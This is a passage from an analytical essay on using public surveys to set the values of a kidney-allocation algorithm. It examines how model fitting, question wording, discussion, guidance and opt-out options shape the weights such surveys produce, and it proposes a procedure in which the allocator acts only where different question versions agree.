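Participants' explanations were harder to fit into a weighted sum. Half of the participants used thresholds or otherwise treated a feature as more than a simple quantity. For example, some considered whether a patient had dependants but not how many. One participant thought a child losing a parent was an enormous harm and didn't want to weigh one child's loss against two children's.

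Suppose this participant treats having any children as worth five extra life-years, and patients in the survey have zero, one or two. A standard linear model can't represent a bonus that stops after the first child. It would spread the bonus out, at roughly 2.5 years per child. Now compare a patient with one child who would gain 12 years and a patient with two children who would gain ten:

| | One child, gains 12 years | Two children, gains 10 years |
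|---|---|---|
| Participant's own rule | 12 + 5 = 17 | 10 + 5 = 15 |
| Fitted linear model | 12 + 2.5 = 14.5 | 10 + 5 = 15 |

The participant would choose the first patient, but the model chooses the second, even though she made no mistakes and always followed the same rule.

Some features also mattered only in combination with others. Two participants cared about a patient's children only if the children were young, or if the patient was young enough that they probably were. Several counted time on the waiting list mainly once it reached five years, because the interviewers had told them that patients on dialysis live for five to ten years on average. If that average changed, their rule would presumably change too, but a fitted weight on waiting time would stay the same.

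Designers could add thresholds and interactions to their simple models, which would help with the participant who counts any number of children equally. But the thresholds differ from person to person, and a model flexible enough to learn all of them would need many more answers and be harder to check. Keswani and colleagues suggest combining weights with explicit rules but have not yet tested this.

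A better reply is that some of what the model loses isn't worth keeping. Many participants ignored small differences to make the choice easier. Suppose someone picks whichever patient would gain more years but ignores any gap of less than five years, in which case she picks whoever has waited longer. She considers three patients:

- X would gain 10 years and has waited six.
- Y would gain 13 years and has waited four.
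- Z would gain 16 years and has waited two.

She prefers X to Y and Y to Z because each of those gaps is only three years, but she prefers Z to X because that gap is six years. These choices form a cycle, so no set of scores can reproduce them. An allocator with one kidney has to break the cycle somewhere, and she would probably accept that it should once she saw the problem.

A model can misrepresent a considered rule or make a careless one look considered, and its accuracy at predicting choices doesn't show which it has done. The interviews are more informative because they include people's reasons. For example, they confirmed that some people treat past drinking as a sign of how well a patient will look after the new kidney, while others blame the patient for it.

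Four of the 20 people interviewed also revised an opinion during the interviews, and six were unsure of some of their judgments. One person had said that work hours after the transplant shouldn't matter, but was then drawn to them as a sign of the patient's quality of life. A model fitted to this person's choices would record only the weight given to work hours.

This is good evidence that simple models sometimes misdescribe people, but it doesn't show how often those errors change who gets the kidney. Twenty people each judged only three pairs, and their stated reasons may not be what drove their choices. Some also confused how they had decided with the policy they would recommend.

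Their views on AI also complicate the argument that the allocator should follow the model. Thirteen of the 20 thought AI could be useful in allocating kidneys, but 17 wanted it used cautiously, with substantial human oversight. If that preference is also a considered value, an allocator that followed the public's values would not make the final decision alone.

### What if no wording is neutral?

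All of this assumes that people have considered values for a survey to reveal or distort. A sceptic could reply that no version of a question is neutral, because each must use some wording and offer some set of options. Rogowski and John cite a large body of research suggesting that people often form their preferences while choosing. If so, there may be no earlier value for the wording to distort.

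Some fairness judgments hardly change when the question does, so survey answers aren't necessarily arbitrary. The sceptic is still right that designers can't find a neutral question and treat its answers as the truth. One stable judgment is the near-unanimous view that a self-driving car should ignore a victim's sex if it has the option. Luptakova and Voorhoeve tested whether 389 British respondents set health priorities differently depending on what they took to be the status quo, and found no robust effect. A sample of that size could miss a small effect, but the result is some evidence that not every judgment depends on its frame.

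People can also form a considered value after being asked about it. Most people have never thought about how to compare a year of life with a year on the waiting list, but they can still work out a view, test it against other cases and defend it. That view can be better or worse informed, and they can later endorse or regret it.

The sceptic's argument is strongest where careful reflection would lead the same person to different answers depending on where she started. Rawls's method allows for this. In the earlier example, a change of wording moved the penalty for a daily drink from three life-years to two. If the respondent could comfortably accept either figure after seeing both questions, she has a range of acceptable weights on drinking rather than an exact one.

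A range is enough to rank many pairs of patients, because the same patient comes first at both ends. Where the order differs between the two ends, the respondent's values don't determine who should come first, and asking her again with more careful wording would only produce false precision. Designers need another way to decide those cases, such as a lottery.

Economists have tried to avoid the problem by asking what people would prefer under ideal conditions. John Harsanyi meant the preferences a person would have if she knew the relevant facts, had thought carefully and was in a suitable state of mind. Rogowski and John call such preferences "laundered" and object that nobody knows how to measure them. Deciding what to remove also requires value judgments, so designers could discard every answer they disliked and present the rest as the public's true view. To guard against this, they would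 have to say in advance which kinds of error they will correct and which reasons they will exclude, and also publish the original answers.

Designers would not have a neutral starting point without surveys either. Experts also respond to wording, as the physicians did in Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem, and any formula they choose reflects a view about fairness. Luptakova and Voorhoeve found that the overwhelming majority of their respondents held views that didn't match the principles commonly used to set health priorities. For example, 44 percent did not always put the more severely ill first, even when the two groups of patients were the same size. These respondents may be wrong, but without a survey, a committee would not know that it had to persuade them.

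## Which survey designs come closer to considered values?

To get more thoughtful answers than a quick forced choice provides, researchers have let people discuss the question, offered them guidance, allowed them to refuse to choose, and asked for principles instead of choices between patients. Discussion has the best evidence that it leads people to reconsider their answers. But no design produces a neutral question, so designers need a rule for what the allocator should do when different versions of a survey give different results.

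### Discussion

*Effect of discussion and deliberation on the public's views of priority setting* (Dolan, Cookson and Ferguson, 1999) reports on 60 patients from two general practices in York, England, who met in ten small groups. Each group met twice, two weeks apart, for about two hours each time. The moderators made sure that everyone could speak but gave no new information. Participants filled in a questionnaire at the start of the first meeting and answered three of its questions again at the end of the second.

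One question listed 21 characteristics and asked whether people with each should get higher, lower or the same priority for health care. At first, about half the participants wanted to give lower priority to smokers, heavy drinkers and users of illegal drugs, but many of them no longer did after the discussions. Across all 21 characteristics, participants made 105 changes towards equal priority and only 17 away from it. Careless answers can't explain this imbalance, because they would have produced about as many changes in each direction.

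The participants may have changed their answers because they reflected, or because they felt uncomfortable about seeming harsh, especially if someone in their group smoked. If each group had pushed its members towards its own view, the changes would have clustered by group, but they were scattered across all ten groups. That doesn't rule out a general reluctance to look harsh, which would affect every group alike. Participants did not soften all their answers, however, which is better evidence for reflection. The number who wanted lower priority for people "largely responsible" for their own illness rose slightly, from 17 to 21.

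It seems odd to become more lenient towards smokers but not towards people who cause their own illness. Participants may have kept the principle but begun to doubt that it applies to smokers, perhaps after hearing how hard it is to quit. This would be the kind of adjustment between principles and judgments that Rawls described. Or the word "smoker" and the phrase "largely responsible" may prompt different reactions, in which case four hours of discussion did not remove a wording effect.

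Dolan and colleagues think discussion made people realise how complicated the choices were. If so, some of those who ended up choosing "the same priority" were unsure and did not necessarily believe in equal treatment. Participants also became less keen on giving the public more say over priorities.

The study had no comparison group that answered twice without talking, so some of the change could have come from having two weeks to think. Answering questions can itself prompt reflection. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023) reports an interview with someone who worked on a resource-allocation system. Its stakeholders might start out caring only about getting resources near their homes. While comparing pairs, they began to wonder whether poverty and income should count too, since other people might care about those. By the end, many had very different priorities, so a model that weighted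 their first and last answers equally would have misrepresented them.

A better study would randomly assign some people to answer twice without a discussion in between, and would collect everyone's answers in private. Privacy matters because people can accept a decision without agreeing with it. *Solidarity and cost management* cites American research in which deliberation made people more willing to abide by group decisions that differed from their own. Researchers can also ask people why they changed their minds. Jansen, Baltussen and colleagues (2020) did this in *The Dutch Citizen Forum on Public Reimbursement of Healthcare*, with eight of the 24 members of a forum that met over three weekends.

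Not everyone supports lotteries after discussion. Dolan and Shaw's *A note on a discussion group study of public preferences regarding priorities* asked 23 York residents about kidney transplants. After discussion, they still wanted to favour younger patients, patients with dependants, and those who would do badly without a transplant. Time on the waiting list mattered less. The penalty for drinking may therefore be less likely to survive discussion than the priority for parents or the young, although the two York studies asked about different kinds of care.

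Discussion also doesn't correct for who takes part. Dolan and colleagues invited 1,000 people, and only 207 were willing to come. At the end of the second meeting, 44 percent of non-smokers but only 13 percent of smokers wanted to give heavy drinkers lower priority, so the result still depended on how many smokers were in the sample.

### Guidance

Guidance is easier to provide than discussion because respondents can read it alone. Kandul, Hertweck and Leicht-Deobald (2026) tested it on 109 science and engineering students in Zurich. In their scenario, an employment agency used an algorithm to allocate job coaching, and 88 percent of white job seekers and 67 percent of Black job seekers got a place. The students chose which of four comparisons between the two groups was the right test of fairness. The guidance used arguments about benefit and desert that also apply to choosing recipients,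 although the students weren't asked to do that.

Fifty-four students picked a test directly from the list. The other 55 answered two questions, and their answers determined the test. One question was about who benefits: everyone who gets coaching, only those who then find a job, or everyone whose prospects the algorithm predicts correctly. The other was whether all job seekers deserve the same benefit, or whether the comparison should cover only people who would find work after coaching, on the grounds that coaching the rest wastes the agency's money.

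The table shows how many students ended up with each test, worked out from the published results. The last column shows what would happen if guided students answered both questions at random.

| What to compare between the groups | No guidance | Guidance | Guidance, random answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share whom the algorithm predicts correctly | 19 | 6 | about 9 |
| Share who get a place | 14 | 8 | about 9 |
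| Share who get a place, among those who would find a job | 17 | 31 | 27.5 |
| Share who get a place and then find a job | 4 | 10 | about 9 |

Kandul and colleagues emphasise the last row because they think that test best captures how much each group benefits. They report the rise from 4 to 10 as significant, with a z-score of 3.28, but these counts give a z-score of about 1.7, below the usual threshold of 1.96. The change across the whole table is unlikely to be due to chance.

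But the guidance changed the options students chose from as well as the arguments they were given. Students who wanted to compare only people who would find work got the third test, whatever they had said about who benefits. Three of the six possible pairs of answers led to that test, so a student who answered at random had a one-in-two chance of getting it, compared with one in four without guidance. The guided students' choices were consistent with random answering (p = 0.64). They may still have thought hard and disagreed with one another, but the experiment can't show that the arguments changed anyone's mind.

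So guidance can frame an issue even when it adds no facts and presents both sides. Kandul and colleagues consider their own guidance beneficial, but recognise that people could use guidance to manipulate preferences. Designers could test for this by having opponents on an issue, such as whether drinking should count, each write a guide based on the same facts. If respondents who read different guides end up closer together than people who read neither, the guides are probably informing them. If each group moves towards the view of its guide's author, the guides are steering them.

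Giving respondents plain facts is less likely to steer their values than giving them arguments. For example, telling them whether drinking caused a patient's kidney failure could correct a mistake about blame without telling them how much blame should count.

### Room to refuse

The dispute over the Moral Machine showed how much an equal-treatment option can change the results. The first experiment in *Indecision Modeling* showed that undecided people still tend to favour one kidney patient when they have to choose. Respondents who had to choose cast a total of 751 votes for the more popular patient in each pair and 149 for the other. Those who could also flip a coin cast 581 votes for the more popular patient and 74 for the other, and flipped the coin 275 times.

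Forcing people to choose shows which patient they lean toward but hides their reluctance to choose. The more popular patients got 83 percent of the forced votes. To reach the same share in the second group, about 195 of the 275 coin flips, or 71 percent, would have had to be votes for the more popular patient instead. That is a weaker preference than among people who chose willingly, who gave the more popular patient 89 percent of their votes.

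This matters most when patients are nearly identical. In the researchers' example, the only difference between two patients is that one has three drinks a week and the other has four. When forced to choose, people overwhelmingly pick the lighter drinker, but most would rather flip a coin if they can. An allocator that penalizes drinking at all would give the lighter drinker the kidney every time.

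A coin flip can mean several things. Respondents may think the claims are equal, find both patients' claims too strong to reject either, or want to avoid responsibility for the decision. In a second experiment, the researchers fitted a model of each explanation to individual people's answers, and none was best for everyone. The familiar assumption that people flip when two patients seem about equally deserving was the best fit for only 29 of the 106 people who ever flipped. (Language models rarely flipped the coin in similar tests, so they can't stand in for undecided respondents.)

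Someone who thinks the claims are equal should be happy with a lottery, whereas someone who feels unqualified to choose may want a doctor to decide. A survey could distinguish these respondents by replacing the coin-flip option with "their claims are equal" and "someone else should decide this". Some people would still use either option to avoid a hard question.

Respondents may also object to every option they are given. In *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?*, Robertson and Salehi (2020) studied San Francisco's school assignment system, in which families ranked schools and an algorithm assigned places to satisfy those rankings where possible. The district introduced the system in 2011, partly to make classrooms more diverse, and voted in 2018 to redesign it because segregation had worsened. The schools would have remained heavily segregated even if every child had got their first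 choice.

Parents could choose among 72 elementary schools, but some couldn't drive their children across the city, and there were few school buses. A council of African American parents wanted good programmes in their own neighbourhoods, but parents couldn't ask for these by ranking existing schools. Robertson and Salehi suggest letting families indicate how much features such as distance or language teaching matter to them, giving them a say in the system's priority rules, and holding public discussions.

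Those parents were choosing for their own children, not judging strangers' claims, so the case provides little evidence of how impartial respondents weigh traits. But fixed menus also limit what survey respondents can express. A respondent who thinks the hospital should recruit more donors can't say so by choosing patient A or B. An open comment box would let the respondent record the objection, but an allocator with one kidney would still have to choose a recipient that day.

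### Principles instead of cases

Designers can also ask people directly for rules. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, asked 1,002 American adults how a chatbot should behave. Participants voted on short statements such as "The AI should not say racist or sexist things" and could add their own. After the researchers removed duplicates and unusable entries, 275 statements remained.

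The researchers used software to sort participants into two groups by how they voted. They then selected statements by a score rather than by total votes, multiplying the share of one group expected to agree by the share of the other. Suppose two-thirds of participants are in one group and 95 percent of them agree with a statement, but only 40 percent of the other group do. Overall support is about 77 percent, but the score is 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.38. The statement would be left out because inclusion required a score of about 0.72.

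Anthropic then trained one model on the public's principles and another on the company's own principles. The two sets shared roughly half their ideas. The models did equally well on tests of language and maths, but the one trained on the public's principles showed less social bias in all nine categories tested.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that this process is a kind of majority rule. The scoring partly addresses this, since a large dissenting group can block a statement. But the software found only two groups. People on dialysis, for instance, would be a tiny part of one or both, so a principle that harmed them could still score 0.9.

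The bigger problem for an allocator is that Huang and colleagues left the model to resolve conflicts between principles. "Help the sickest first" and "save the most years of life" could both win nearly everyone's support, because people can agree with one without giving up any of the other. When there is only one kidney, the two principles may favour different patients, and the votes don't show which principle should take priority.

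Later exercises have returned to cases but also asked for reasons. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked possible chatbot answers and explained their rankings. They agreed about 80 percent of the time with rankings that a model derived from the company's published rules. OpenAI changed some rules in response. It acknowledges that participants judged behaviours in isolation, without weighing principles against one another, and that it didn't check its final proposals with them.

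In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) published the criteria that these participants wrote and rated. When the researchers used the criteria to score new answers, people preferred the higher-scoring of two answers a little over 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Disagreement between people explains some of the errors, since the scores match the crowd's combined ranking on about 75 percent of pairs. Some criteria also contradict each other. For a question about polygyny in Senegal, one criterion was that the model should avoid religious commentary, and another was that it should include the Islamic context.

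Stated principles are therefore most useful for deciding which traits an allocator may consider at all, while choices between cases are most useful for estimating how much those traits count. Using both also lets designers show respondents where their principles and choices conflict. Someone who says that drinking shouldn't matter, but consistently picks the lighter drinker, can then decide whether she stands by the principle or the choices.

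### Acting only where the frames agree

Even a respondent who has discussed the question, read the facts and been free to refuse has answered one particular wording. Designers can measure how much the wording matters and let the allocator act only when it doesn't change who comes first. One procedure would be:

1. Decide which traits to exclude, such as disability, before looking at any weights.
2. Write several versions of the question that describe the same facts, including one that lets people refuse to choose.
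3. Randomly assign respondents to versions, and ask some questions again a few days later in the same words.
4. Estimate a full set of weights from each version, and report each weight as a range.
5. Let the allocator give the kidney to a patient only if that patient comes first under every version.
6. Otherwise, hold a lottery among the patients who come first under at least one version, or have a named person decide and explain why.

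In the earlier two-patient example, A would gain ten more years than B but had four more drinks a day. Asking who should go without the kidney, rather than who should get it, cut the penalty for each daily drink from three life-years to two, so the lead A needed fell from twelve years to eight. A's ten-year lead is enough only when the question is who should go without, so the allocator should not decide.

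If A's lead were more than 12 years or less than eight, the allocator could decide. A third patient who did not drink but would gain only five years would rank below both A and B under either version, so she would not be in the lottery.

Designers should run each version's weights as a complete set. Combining the highest weight on drinking from one version with the lowest weight on life-years from another might produce a set that matches nobody's answers. The published ranges should be in a common unit, such as life-years per drink, because the raw weights also depend on how predictably people answered.

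Asking a question twice in the same wording helps researchers judge whether a change in wording affects answers. If 15 percent of answers change when people see the same wording twice, and 16 percent change when the wording changes, the new wording has added almost nothing to ordinary inconsistency. If 30 percent change with the new wording, the wording matters a good deal. After answering each version separately, respondents could also see both together and say which answer they stand by, which might narrow the range of answers.

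Agreement between forced-choice versions of a survey isn't enough to show a considered preference. All of them would probably rank a patient who has three drinks a week ahead of one who has four, although most people would rather flip a coin. If most respondents decline to choose between two such patients when the survey lets them, the allocator should treat the case as unresolved.

The method that Johnston and colleagues tested for critical care policies also considers a set of possible weights, but it always ends with a recommendation, while this procedure sometimes doesn't. When there is no recommendation, a lottery makes most sense if respondents think the claims are equal. Having a person decide is more useful if the answer depends on something missing from the record, such as whether drinking caused the kidney failure. That person could be biased too, so they should have to give written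 reasons that patients can challenge.

### What the procedure costs

Each version needs its own respondents. At the dropout rate in the kidney study by Keswani and colleagues, a survey with three versions would need to recruit about 4,200 people to end up with 400 for each. A smaller survey would produce wider ranges. If the two estimates above were uncertain by 0.4 and 0.3 life-years per drink, the full range would run from 1.7 to 3.4. The allocator would then have to leave the choice between A and B unresolved whenever A's lead was between 6.8 and 13.6 years.

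The allocator would also decide fewer cases, because adding a version can make a resolved case unresolved but never the reverse. Designers should count the unresolved cases on a real waiting list before promising that the system will save time. If people would have to decide most cases anyway, a simpler published rule might be better.

Someone also has to choose the versions. Nearly identical wordings would get matching answers and make the allocator look more reliable than it is, while one bizarre wording could stop it from acting. A sensible test is whether a respondent who saw two versions together would recognise them as the same choice. With two patients and one kidney, "Who should get the kidney?" and "Who should go without?" pass this test. A question about a kidney and one about tuition aid don't, because people may have good reasons to answer them differently.

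Even this test requires some judgment, for example about whether a version may call the patient "an alcoholic" instead of giving the number of drinks. Designers should publish the list of versions before collecting answers and invite people who oppose the allocator to add their own versions.
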